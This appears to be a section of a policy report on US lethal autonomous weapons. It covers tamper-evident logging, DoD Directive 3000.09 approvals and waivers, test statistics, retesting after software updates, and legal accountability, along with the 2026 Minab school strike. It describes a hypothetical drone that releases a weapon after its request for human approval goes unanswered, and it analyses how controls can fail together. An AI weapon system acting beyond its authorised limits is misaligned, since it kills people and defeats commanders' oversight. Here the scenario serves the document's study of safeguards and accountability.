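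Schneier and Kelsey's method also limits this damage. The machine encrypts each entry with a key derived from that entry's authentication key, and destroys both keys soon afterwards. An enemy who captured an aircraft in the twentieth minute could not read the earlier entries, but might still find the target-recognition model in the aircraft's memory.

Because the chain runs over the encrypted entries, an inspector without a security clearance can check that nobody has altered them. Headquarters can also release keys for some types of entry and withhold others. A congressional investigator might receive the times, the orders and the supervisor's actions without the sensor data. The investigator could then establish whether someone pressed stop, but somebody independent with clearance would have to see the pictures to judge whether the target looked like a bus.

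The record-keeping clauses in the two bills set no retention period. Evidence of civilian deaths can emerge months or years after a strike, so deleting routine logs after 30 days could destroy the only record of a strike that nobody had yet questioned. Limited storage is a weak reason to delete them. If every entry included a one-megabyte image, the mission's log would take up 216 gigabytes, and the logs of a thousand such missions would take up 216 terabytes, which a modest data centre can hold.

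If the department does delete entries, Crosby and Wallach describe a way to do it openly. The aircraft marks important entries as it writes them, and the department can later use the tree to prove that nobody removed a marked one. This works only if the aircraft marks the right entries at the start. For the twelve aircraft, a safe rule would be to mark everything connected with any candidate target, because a strike that seemed routine may later be investigated.

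### How far flight recorders are a model

Large aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958, and modern ones record more than 1,000 parameters, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). *Robot Accident Investigation* gives their usual capacity as 17 to 25 hours, after which new data overwrites the old. Some car recorders keep only 30 seconds. A recording that short would cover the 20-second countdown to a strike, but not the previous half hour of looking at the same vehicle.

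Sokolov says a flight recorder is valuable mainly because of who controls it. The manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator supervises its opening, so nobody has to rely on the airline's word. A military, however, may own both the weapon and the recorder and also run the investigation. An outside anchor restores some of that independence because it prevents the military from rewriting the record unnoticed, but the military can still decide who reads it.

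Airlines also rarely have to search for a flight recorder while under fire. An expendable weapon is more like an aircraft that transmits its most important data throughout the flight, on the assumption that nobody will find the wreck.

### A reviewer's checks

A reviewer can test most of these claims on a copy of the log from an exercise:

- Reconstruct one engagement from the log alone, without help from the program office, and list every question it leaves open.
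- Change one digit in an old entry, and separately delete the final minute. The checking software should report both.
- Ask the program office to rewrite the whole log with its own keys, then compare the result with the hash that the outside party holds.
- Compare the recorded releases with the number of weapons missing from the aircraft.
- Run the saved images through the recorded version of the model and look for scores that differ.
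- For expendable weapons, ask how many test flights left a record that continued to impact, including flights under jamming.
- Ask who last checked a log from a real mission, when they did it, and what they found.

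## Testing and certifying the controls before use

Before the twelve aircraft fly a real mission, senior officials have to approve them twice, lawyers have to review them, and testers have to show that the controls work.

### What the senior officials check

The first approval comes before formal development, at a decision point called Milestone B for the largest programs and at the end of preliminary design for others. A company can therefore design the aircraft and build prototypes before any senior official examines them.

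At that stage the officials judge plans. Under the Department of Defense directive, they verify that the design allows for human judgment, that the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for risks to everything else in the area, and that the program has planned realistic tests, including tests against an adversary.

Before fielding a weapon, the program must have demonstrated that its displays, training and tactics let people exercise judgment. The more harm an unintended engagement or a hijacked weapon could do, the more demanding the tests should be. The program must also show that it can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct unwanted behaviour, and that someone is monitoring for changes in data, surroundings or use that could cause failures. This checklist has no pass marks, so two weapons with very different test records could both satisfy it.

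"Fielding" means making a weapon available for operational use, regardless of how the department bought it. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding. A program office that took prototypes to a war zone would have to explain whether it was using them in combat or experimenting with them.

### Exemptions and waivers

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review: semi-autonomous weapons, supervised guns that protect bases and crewed ships, supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming. Exempt weapons still need rigorous testing. The department's acquisition guidance must also require programs to document why a weapon is exempt, and a reviewer should ask for that document first.

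The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers those with no mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously, so it depends on intent. Tan notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous in use only because of doctrine and policy. If the twelve aircraft arrived set to require human approval, their program office might claim the exemption, and changing the setting later would create a weapon that nobody had reviewed. The directive forbids combatant commanders to use an exempt weapon autonomously without approval, but this works only if they notice that they are doing so. It would be safer to test the most autonomous behaviour the software can perform, whatever the setting.

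Any of the four officials involved in the two approvals can ask the Deputy Secretary for an urgent-need waiver. The waiver covers the approvals and their checklists but not the directive's separate requirements for testing, training and legal review, so a weapon with a waiver should still have a test record.

Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defense act requires the department to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of a waiver. The notice must include the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified but may include a classified annex, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*. They also propose requiring an update whenever a waiver outlasts its expected duration. Because the notice follows the waiver, a weapon could be in combat for a month before the committees learned of the waiver.

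The committees also receive an annual report, due through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act added legal reviews to that report, according to AGORA.

There is little public evidence that the senior review has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department would not clarify the matter after the 2023 revision. The review may have deterred risky proposals, or programs may have stayed within the exemptions or obtained waivers. Either way, nobody outside the department can tell how well the review catches bad designs.

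### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. They must do this when they study, develop, acquire or adopt the weapon. The article does not prescribe a method or require states to publish the results.

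The United States signed Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions but never ratified it, so it is not bound by Article 36 and reviews weapons under its own policy. A Defense Department directive requires a preliminary legal review before development and a complete one before fielding. The military services must also have lawyers review modifications.

A lawyer reviewing an autonomous weapon should give a final opinion only after seeing the test results. For a rifle, the lawyer can ask whether its bullets cause unnecessary suffering and leave the aiming to the soldier. In an autonomous weapon, software helps distinguish targets from civilians, so the lawyer also needs to know how often and where it confuses them.

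That opinion may well be conditional. Using the twelve aircraft might be lawful over empty desert but not beside a town. The commander's mission order should repeat any such condition, since a commander who never sees the opinion could otherwise send the aircraft to the town. Even a favourable review does not make a particular attack lawful.

### Who certifies the tests

Under the directive, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees test standards, approves test plans for major programs and evaluates the results for weapons the office oversees. The director has a representative on the working group that supports the senior review, but no vote in the review itself. The under secretary responsible for acquisition is one of the three officials who approve fielding.

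U.S. Senator Kelly's bill S. 4682, introduced on 4 June, would strengthen the director's position by requiring certification before weapons that can attack without human supervision are fielded. This would be an improvement because the person judging the tests would not also be responsible for delivering the weapon.

A certificate should list the software version, the conditions tested, the number of trials and failures, and the mission bounds outside which the evidence no longer applies. Without these details, it would be of limited use to a commander.

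### Testing each control

Most engineering requirements describe what a system must do. *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Fasano and Silva, 2026) argues that nobody can exhaustively predict how AI-based autonomy will behave, so autonomous systems also need "negative requirements", which define what a system must never do under any conditions. The paper proposes deriving these prohibitions from known hazards, tracing each one to a part of the design, and testing it in staged scenarios.

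Their Naval Postgraduate School thesis develops a framework for undersea vehicles and reports no experiments. The idea suits mission bounds well, since "never release a weapon outside the 4 km²" is already a negative requirement. It works less well for "never attack civilians", because the aircraft can follow that rule only as well as its software recognises civilians.

For the twelve aircraft, the tests might look like this:

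| Control | What testers stage | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Halt and hand-off triggers | Flights across each boundary at different speeds and in different winds; total, intermittent and one-way jamming | The aircraft could still release a weapon, or it resumes the attack by itself |
| Command channel | Replayed, delayed and altered orders; orders from a valid key that lacks the authority | The aircraft obeys a bad order, or ignores a genuine one sent among them |
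| Log | Changed, deleted and reordered entries; a power cut during writing | The checking software misses a change, or the earlier entries become unreadable |
| Supervisor | Wrong targets at unexpected moments, with the usual number of aircraft and normal radio traffic | The stop order takes effect after weapon release |

Testers need measurements that don't depend on the aircraft's own log. If an aircraft calculates that it is 50 metres inside the boundary when it is really 50 metres outside, its log will show a pass, so a separate tracking system has to record its actual position. An inert weapon with a recorder on the release circuit shows whether the aircraft would have fired.

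The trials must also include legitimate targets and genuine orders. An aircraft that never attacked anything would pass every test of its halt triggers, and one that rejected every message would pass every test with forged commands.

Supervisors are harder to test because they know they are in a test. Someone told to expect wrong targets will look for them much more carefully than someone three hours into a routine exercise. Testers should therefore insert rare failures without warning into exercises that seem to have another purpose. They should also report how many stop orders came too late, as well as the average response time.

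### Failures that disable several controls at once

Satellite navigation signals carry the time as well as position, and many systems set their clocks from them. If an enemy broadcasts false signals, an aircraft that relies on them could get both its location and the time wrong. It might then cross the boundary without triggering a halt, keep attacking after the 30 minutes are up, accept an expired order, and record the wrong times in its log. The supervisor's map would also show the false position. This single failure would weaken all four controls, even if each had passed its own test.

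A shared cause of failure can greatly raise the chance that several safeguards fail at once. Suppose a bad strike goes ahead only if three safeguards all fail, and each fails in one dangerous case in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one case in a million. But if a false signal disables all three in one dangerous case in 1,000, the combined failure rate is about one in 1,000, which is a thousand times higher. A program office that multiplies the failure rates from separate tests is assuming that no such shared cause exists.

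Testers can't try every combination of halt conditions, but they can try many. The seven conditions listed earlier for the twelve aircraft make 21 pairs and 35 groups of three. Testers can reasonably start with all the pairs, then test the larger groups that a single cause, such as jamming or a power failure, could produce.

At least one trial should rehearse a mission in which several things go wrong at once. Testers could jam the link while an aircraft is near its mission boundary and its supervisor is dealing with another aircraft, then give the logs to investigators who were not there. If the investigators cannot work out what happened, the logging has failed, even if every entry is authentic.

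### How much a clean test record proves

If a control fails with probability *p* each time testers challenge it, the chance that it passes all *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any failure rate that would make passing every trial less than 5% likely. The highest rate they can't rule out, called the 95% upper bound, is the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. It is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

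| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 3 days |
| 300 | about 1% | 30 days |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 300 days |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | over 8 years |

Three hundred trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but supporting a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

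Trials provide evidence about a control only if they challenge it. If an aircraft never approached the boundary in 300 flights, those flights provide no evidence about the boundary trigger.

Staging boundary crossings tests the trigger in far fewer flights than waiting for crossings to occur in ordinary missions. Suppose an aircraft would drift towards the boundary in one real mission in 200, and 300 staged crossings show that the trigger fails less than 1% of the time. Fewer than one mission in 20,000 should then end in an unstopped crossing. Showing the same with ordinary flights would take about 60,000 missions without an unstopped crossing. The staged result depends on the one-in-200 rate, which is an estimate and which an enemy could raise by interfering with navigation.

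The trials also have to be independent. Testers who fly all twelve aircraft together 25 times get 300 results, but the aircraft share software, weather and terrain. If they tend to fail together, the evidence is closer to that from 25 trials, which supports only an upper bound of about 11% on the failure rate. Similarly, 300 trials with ten supervisors still test only a small sample of supervisors.

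One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and the program would need about 470 trials in all, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%. If engineers fix the fault, they can discard the failure only if they also discard the earlier successes and start counting again, since the repaired system is a different one.

A program office could also keep running batches of 300 trials until one had no failures. If the true failure rate is 1%, a single batch has about a 5% chance of having no failures, but the chance that at least one of ten batches has none is about 40%. A reviewer should ask how many batches testers ran, including any they abandoned.

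### What simulation can add

A computer might run 30,000 simulated crossings in a day, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to the simulated world. If ice on an antenna makes one real crossing in 500 fail, and the simulator doesn't model ice, even a million clean runs won't reveal the problem. Three hundred field trials would have about a 45% chance of revealing it, provided they were flown year-round.

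The failure rate in the field is at most the rate from causes the simulator reproduces plus the rate from causes it leaves out. Simulation can lower the first rate almost without limit, but only field trials give evidence about the second.

Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for proving that there are none. Engineers can search thousands of combinations of wind, speed and jamming for the worst ones, then repeat those in flight tests.

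To check the simulator, testers should use it to predict the field results beforehand, then compare the predicted and actual measurements as well as whether each test passed. If it predicts that aircraft will turn back 60 to 80 metres inside the boundary, but real ones turn back 20 to 90 metres inside it, the simulator is leaving out something that affects the turns, even though every aircraft stayed within bounds.

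### Testing again after an update

Test results apply only to the version tested. Retraining a target-recognition model can change millions of its parameters, so a model retrained to reject a new decoy may also start to mistake a lorry for a radar vehicle.

The directive requires retesting after changes to make sure critical safety features still work. It also requires that engineers be able to reprogram weapons rapidly. These requirements conflict when testing is slow. At ten trials a day, 300 trials take a month, so a program that updated its software monthly would replace each version just as testing on it finished.

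Separating the parts that enforce the limits from the parts that change would let testers reuse some evidence after an update. Fasano and Silva propose a "sidecar", a separate software component that enforces the prohibitions while engineers update the mission software. If the clock, the boundary check and the command authentication are all in an unchanged sidecar, much of the evidence about them remains valid, but testers still have to check the sidecar's connections to the new software. Earlier evidence about how well the software recognises radar vehicles, and how well supervisors catch its mistakes, no longer applies.

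A quick first check is to run the new model on images saved from earlier trials and look for answers that used to be right and are now wrong. If engineers tune each version on the same images, the model will eventually pass this check without having improved, so testers should keep some images that the developers never see.

Evidence can also become outdated when the software stays the same, for instance because an enemy introduces a new decoy. The directive calls for new senior approvals only when a changed weapon differs substantially from the approved one. Twelve small monthly updates could each seem insubstantial but together produce a very different weapon, so reviewers should compare each version with the approved one, not just with the previous month's.

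Congress has considered two approaches to retesting. The Coons-Reed bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would require routine testing of prototypes and deployed systems throughout their lives. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have the Pentagon write procedures for "rapidly fielding" weapons after material changes to their software, models or data, and set timelines for re-evaluating them. The House text does not define a material change, so the Pentagon could decide how much retesting to skip.

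### Speed and the capacity to test

The Arms Control Association reported a two-thirds cut to the operational test office's budget. The military services would still carry out their own tests, so the cut would mainly reduce independent scrutiny of those tests. Kelly's certification requirement depends on that scrutiny.

The department argues that slowness is dangerous too. In a January 2026 strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". When he ordered faster work on counter-drone defences in October, a spokesperson for the task force in charge said that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A further memo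 targeted the long approval processes for buying and fielding such defences (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The department's new command for autonomous warfare is also meant to address an acquisition system that lags behind technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*).

This argument is strongest for defending bases, where troops may die before a working gun is approved. But supervised guns that protect a base from drones are already exempt from senior review, so abolishing that review would not bring them into service sooner. The argument is weaker for the twelve aircraft, which search for targets and could mistakenly kill people who were in no danger before the aircraft arrived.

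Cutting the number of testers does not necessarily save time. At ten trials a day, 3,000 trials take 300 days. A program with ten times the ranges, aircraft and staff could finish in 30. The House committee's draft would create a register of test sites, including sites at universities and companies, and authorise regional test hubs. The negotiated bill from the U.S. House of Representatives has sections on those hubs, the test office's deputy directors and an alternative testing pathway for designated programs. More sites would shorten the queue for trials, but someone independent would still have to judge the results.

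Another law, the fiscal 2026 act, will be little help in the short term. It ordered a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models, but the framework is not due until June 2027 and the assessments of major systems are not due until January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year within the department. A targeting model that a few dozen supervisors use might escape assessment.

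A better compromise is to field a weapon early with less freedom. The House draft covers "conditional or temporary operational use", with measures to reduce the risk. At first, the twelve aircraft could need a supervisor's approval before every strike. Each approval request would test their target recognition, as long as someone other than the approving supervisor later checked whether the target was correct. After 3,000 varied requests with no mistakes, the department would have evidence for considering human-on-the-loop operation. It would still need separate trials of whether supervisors can veto a bad strike in time, because the approval requests would not have tested that.

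## Investigating an engagement and enforcing the duties

Suppose that 18 minutes into the search, aircraft 7 detects a vehicle that scores 0.93, just below the 0.95 required for an attack, and refers the decision to the supervisor. Nobody answers. The commander's order requires the aircraft to abort after 60 seconds without a reply, but after 65 seconds it releases a weapon. The vehicle is a minibus, and four people die.

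### What happens after the strike

An investigation would have six steps:

1. Stop similar missions. The fault may be in the software, so this should cover every aircraft with the same version, whichever unit flies it.
2. Preserve the records. Before anyone installs an update, technicians copy the logs of all twelve aircraft and the console, the radio recordings, the signed order and the exact software. They check the logs against the hash that an outside party holds.
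3. Reconstruct events. Investigators interview the supervisor and others on duty separately, before the log can reshape their memories. They also need witnesses and hospital records, because the aircraft recorded a vehicle and not who was in it.
4. Assign responsibility. The investigator should come from outside the commander's chain of command, since the commander's own decisions are part of the case.
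5. Correct the fault, and test the repaired system as a new version.
6. Report the findings to the families, to Congress and to every unit with the same software.

Making the other aircraft wait for human approval, instead of grounding them, may not be enough. Aircraft 7 attacked without receiving the answer it had requested, and an approval mode may rely on the same code. A base under rocket fire, however, cannot switch off its only gun after a gun elsewhere hits the wrong target. Its commander might instead keep friendly aircraft away from the gun until engineers find the cause.

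### How the finding depends on the log

Investigators have to explain both why nobody answered and why the aircraft attacked anyway. The supervisor's silence could have several causes:

| What the records prove | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The request never reached the console, although the aircraft was still receiving messages | The link failed in one direction, which a trigger that checks only incoming messages cannot detect |
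| The request was fifth in the supervisor's queue | One person had too many aircraft, which was the commander's decision |
| The supervisor opened the picture and did nothing | The supervisor may have relied on the order, under which silence was safe |
| Nobody was at the console | The supervisor left, or a handover went wrong |

With the earlier figures, the answer to the fifth queued request takes effect after 62 seconds, so even an attentive supervisor would have missed the deadline.

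The attack needs its own explanation:

| What the records prove | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The aircraft's settings treated silence as permission | Somebody loaded the wrong settings or changed the right ones |
| After 45 seconds a new image scored 0.96, and the software dropped the request and began its usual 20-second countdown | The manufacturer let one high score cancel a request, and the testers missed it |
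| The weapon left without any command from the software | The release circuit failed |

Suppose investigators establish from the log that the request was fifth in the queue and that a new image cancelled it. An earlier answer might have saved the minibus, but under the order, the supervisor could expect silence to stop the attack. The people who built and tested the software therefore bear most of the responsibility. If the commander had signed an order allowing the attack to proceed without an answer, the overloaded queue would be the central failure, and the commander would have to justify it.

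Now suppose the enemy shot down aircraft 7 on its way home, before it transmitted the second image. The console would hold a complete record of the supervisor's silence but nothing about the software's mistake. Investigators could easily blame the supervisor just because the supervisor's failure was better documented. They should instead report that they do not know why the aircraft attacked.

### Who may have to answer, and on what standard

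| Who | What someone has to prove | Example from the minibus case |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Intent or, in some courts, recklessness for a war crime; negligence for dereliction of duty under US military law | Leaving the console without a relief |
| Commander | The same for the commander's own orders; for subordinates' crimes, that the commander knew or should have known | Ignoring reports that one person could not handle twelve aircraft |
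| Approving official | Usually a breach of department rules, since the directive creates no offence of approving a weapon on thin evidence | Approving the aircraft without any tests of one-way jamming |
| State | That its forces broke international law, without having to prove any individual guilty | Attacking without feasible precautions |
| Manufacturer | A defect, and that no special defence applies | Software that departed from its specification |

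In the United States, the manufacturer has a strong defence. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. If the specification required an abort after 60 seconds of silence, the log from aircraft 7 could be used to defeat that defence. If the specification did not cover how a new image should affect an open request, the case would be much harder.

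Even when victims can prove that a state is responsible, a court may refuse to hear their claim. In 1998 US cruise missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan, and its owners later sued. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to hear the claim in 2010, holding that it raised a political question, which courts should leave to the elected branches. A government may still pay compensation voluntarily.

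### Command responsibility and opaque software

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be criminally responsible for subordinates' crimes. A prosecutor must prove that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I contain one version of the doctrine, and the statute of the International Criminal Court contains another. Neither treaty binds the United States, but a US military commission applied the doctrine in 1945, when it convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita over atrocities by his troops.

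The doctrine fits the minibus strike badly because it requires that a subordinate committed a crime. An aircraft cannot commit a crime, and a supervisor who answers too slowly has not committed a war crime. A prosecutor would do better to examine the commander's own decision to launch.

That still requires evidence about what the commander knew. The protocol's test is whether commanders had information that should have led them to the right conclusion. The court's "should have known" test is broader and can cover a commander who never asked. If the testers had warned in writing that the software confused minibuses with radar vehicles, and the commander knew that a bus route crossed the area, both tests would be fairly easy to meet. If nobody had tested the software on minibuses, the commander might escape liability under the protocol's test but not the court's.

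Nobody can read a neural network's reasons for scoring a minibus at 0.96, just as commanders cannot read a soldier's mind. Commanders judge soldiers by training and past conduct, and they can judge software by its test record in much the same way. The comparison has limits, because a commander has a lifetime's experience of how people make mistakes and very little of how a model does.

A harder case is a commander who knows only an error rate. If one strike in 100 hits the wrong vehicle, a mission with six strikes has about a 6% chance of at least one mistake, and 50 such missions have a 95% chance. The commander can be nearly certain that a strike will go wrong during the campaign without knowing which one. The law already permits artillery fire even though every gunner knows that some shells will land wide, but it requires feasible precautions and forbids attacks whose expected harm to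 civilians is excessive.

However, shells scatter around the aiming point in a pattern that gunners can predict, while a model may misidentify the same kind of minibus every time. After one such strike, the commander has specific information about a fault that could recur. Launching the same aircraft along the same bus route the next day would therefore be much closer to recklessness than firing another shell.

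An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, considers a commander with 90 seconds to act on a recommendation from software they did not build and cannot fully audit. It suggests that units keep a record of each AI-derived strike, including the model, its confidence score, how people verified the target, and any doubts about the training data. These records would be good evidence of what a commander knew, provided someone filled them in before learning how the strike turned out.

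### Whether there is a responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime by an autonomous weapon, because the programmers could not predict what it would do, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

Defenders of existing law reply that it already covers the people who deploy the weapon. Whoever plans an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military, whether a person or a program picks them. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that when armed forces use AI to support targeting decisions, the duty to verify must include precautions that ensure the system is accurate and reliable. On that view, a commander who launched an untested model would have broken the law at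 launch, even if nobody could have predicted the particular strike.

This reply works for most versions of the minibus case, because investigators can trace an overloaded supervisor or a changed setting to somebody's decision. It does not work if everyone tested the aircraft thoroughly and had no reason to expect that a new image would cancel a request. In that version nobody is criminally guilty, just as nobody is guilty when a well-maintained missile develops a fault and hits a house. So the gap is real but not unique to autonomous weapons, although autonomy widens it by adding failures that nobody foresaw.

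A more common difficulty is that many people each contribute a little to a failure. The programmers let one score cancel a request, the testers did not try that sequence, the officials accepted the tests, and the commander gave one supervisor twelve aircraft. Perhaps none of these decisions was bad enough to punish. If the mission order names whoever accepted each risk, investigators can at least ask that person why.

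### The school strike at Minab

The most relevant real case of 2026 is the strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, although it did not involve an autonomous weapon. Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school on 28 February, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran. Investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that US forces were using the AI-powered Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons.

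A UN fact-finding mission, which reported in September, appears to be the only official inquiry with published findings. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that US forces were responsible and had committed a war crime, a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. According to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the school was clearly identifiable and saw no evidence of military use. It concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, had not verified it adequately, and had acted recklessly.

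*UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) describes the mission as finding that the US targeted the building intentionally. In the passages the article quotes, the mission described a failure to identify the building as a school and based wilfulness on recklessness, so it did not need to find that anyone had set out to kill children.

Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, so it had to infer much of what American planners knew. Lawyers disagree about the result. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the reasoning, while Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The reported findings concern the failure to verify the target and do not establish what part AI played.

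The Pentagon's own inquiry might settle that, but it had published nothing by mid-September. A preliminary assessment blamed outdated data, according to the law and policy site Just Security. The Defense Intelligence Agency had classified the building as military because it once belonged to a naval base next door. The school was physically separated from the base some time between 2013 and 2016.

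凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a later Chinese account of American reporting, reports that analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

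The newsletter headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) overstates AI's role. The newsletter's own summary of Bloomberg's reporting lists old intelligence and images and staffing cuts alongside overreliance on AI. Former military officials cited by Military Times blamed humans instead of AI, because people had supplied the stale data. The Opinio Juris article *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes the more useful point that AI can carry an existing error into a decision faster and leave fewer chances to catch it.

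The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model built in, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If checking each target against recent images took ten minutes, 21 analysts could check them all in an eight-hour shift. If each check took three hours, the same shift would need 375 analysts. A commander who cannot supply that many people can approve fewer targets instead.

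Several writers have considered whether individuals could face charges. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) argues that the attack may be criminal if it resulted from recklessness, even though nobody meant to hit a school. A passage in *Minab Revisited* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2026) considers a charge under Article 92 of the US military code more realistic, because a prosecutor would need to prove only that someone culpably neglected a duty.

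The Minab strike is strong evidence about enforcement, though weak evidence about autonomous weapons. People approved the strike, and the law on verifying targets plainly applied to them. More than six months later, the United States had still not published an official account of who had checked what.

### Duties with exceptions built in

Directive 3000.09 binds the U.S. Department of Defense, but the department can rewrite it or waive parts of it. Senator Kelly's bill would be harder to change if it became law, though it also contains exceptions.

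The phrase "to the maximum extent practicable" applies to all six of the bill's design requirements, including the one on records. Three of them (supervision, intervention and manual control) apply only "when appropriate given system design". That second phrase is also in the bill's definition of "ultimate human responsibility", so it weakens two provisions that otherwise look firm: the general duty to let people exercise that responsibility, and the test director's certification that a weapon allows it.

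The reference to system design allows a circular argument. If the manufacturer left out the radio to save weight, the program office could argue that supervision is not appropriate given the design, even though the requirement was meant to influence that design.

There is a good case for some flexibility. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so an absolute duty of live supervision could rule out a homing torpedo that has left its ship. A gun that has 4.5 seconds to stop a shell cannot wait for a person to consider whether to veto the shot. Congress cannot foresee every future weapon, and if a law requires the impossible, officials will get used to granting exceptions. They could then start exempting weapons that could have complied.

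Congress could keep the flexibility but require programs to justify using it. The program office would have to identify the duty it cannot meet, explain why, and name the safeguard that replaces it. An official outside the program would sign the explanation, and the defense committees would get a copy. A torpedo program could write this explanation in a page, but the designer who left out the radio would find it much harder to justify that choice.

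Even then, none of the bill's nine sections sets a penalty for breaking it, gives victims a right to sue, or lets outsiders inspect the software. The Diplomatic Insight's *How ‘Epic Fury’ Exposed International Humanitarian Law’s Fatal Gap* argues that no legal mechanism lets victims' families or international investigators compel a state to disclose its targeting data and AI recommendations.

A dispute over Israel's targeting in Gaza shows what happens without such access. The Cove recounts that journalists, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported in 2024 that staff had approved recommendations from a system called Lavender after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military called the journalists' figures baseless and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Timestamps on the approvals could largely settle how long staff took, but outsiders cannot see them.

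The same records would help an enemy, so it is better to give them to an investigator who has a security clearance, does not answer to the commander, and can publish conclusions without the underlying images.

### An incident repository

Kelly's bill would also create a central repository for failures and near misses. Units would have to report cases in which a system selected a target against its commander's intent, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed". Even if the supervisor had stopped aircraft 7 in time, the unit would have had to report that the aircraft nearly attacked a minibus.

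Pooling reports helps because a rare fault looks like a fluke to any one unit. If a fault appears once in 2,000 engagements and each unit carries out 200, a unit has about a 10% chance of seeing it. Twenty units carry out 4,000 engagements between them, so they can expect two cases and have an 86% chance of at least one. Once the repository has circulated a report, later commanders will also find it harder to argue that they could not have known about the fault.

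The bill requires the department to model reporting, "to the extent practicable", on aviation safety systems. In the best-known American system, pilots and controllers send reports to NASA, the space agency, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish people, although this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. People have a reason to report their mistakes honestly because NASA has no power over their careers.

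The bill could have copied more of this. The Defense Department would run the repository itself, and the section that creates it does not require that reports be kept out of disciplinary files. A separate clause protects operators who raise concerns about a weapon's reliability or interface, but it does not clearly protect a supervisor who admits to missing a request. That supervisor may be the only person who knows why the request was missed.

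The US Air Force's way of investigating crashes offers a partial answer. One board investigates for safety and can promise witnesses confidentiality. A separate investigation produces a report for the public and any legal proceedings. After the minibus strike, a similar split would let engineers learn quickly from the supervisor while lawyers built their case from the logs. Confidentiality should not cover deliberate or reckless harm, or it would become a way to conceal a crime.

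### Congress and the civilian-harm offices

The congressional defense committees would receive the repository's findings in classified briefings at least twice a year. The bill would also require regular reports for six years on which autonomous weapons the department was developing or fielding. Members could use this information to ask better questions, though they would be unable to repeat classified answers in public.

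The Minab inquiry shows that a request achieves little by itself. The inquiry began in March with interviews of service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article also relays a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July. Two months later, the Pentagon had not published them.

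Congress has stronger tools, including subpoenas and control of the budget. In the fiscal 2026 defense act, it held back part of the Defense Secretary's travel money until the department handed over unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats. But using them takes a majority, and a majority from the president's own party may be unwilling.

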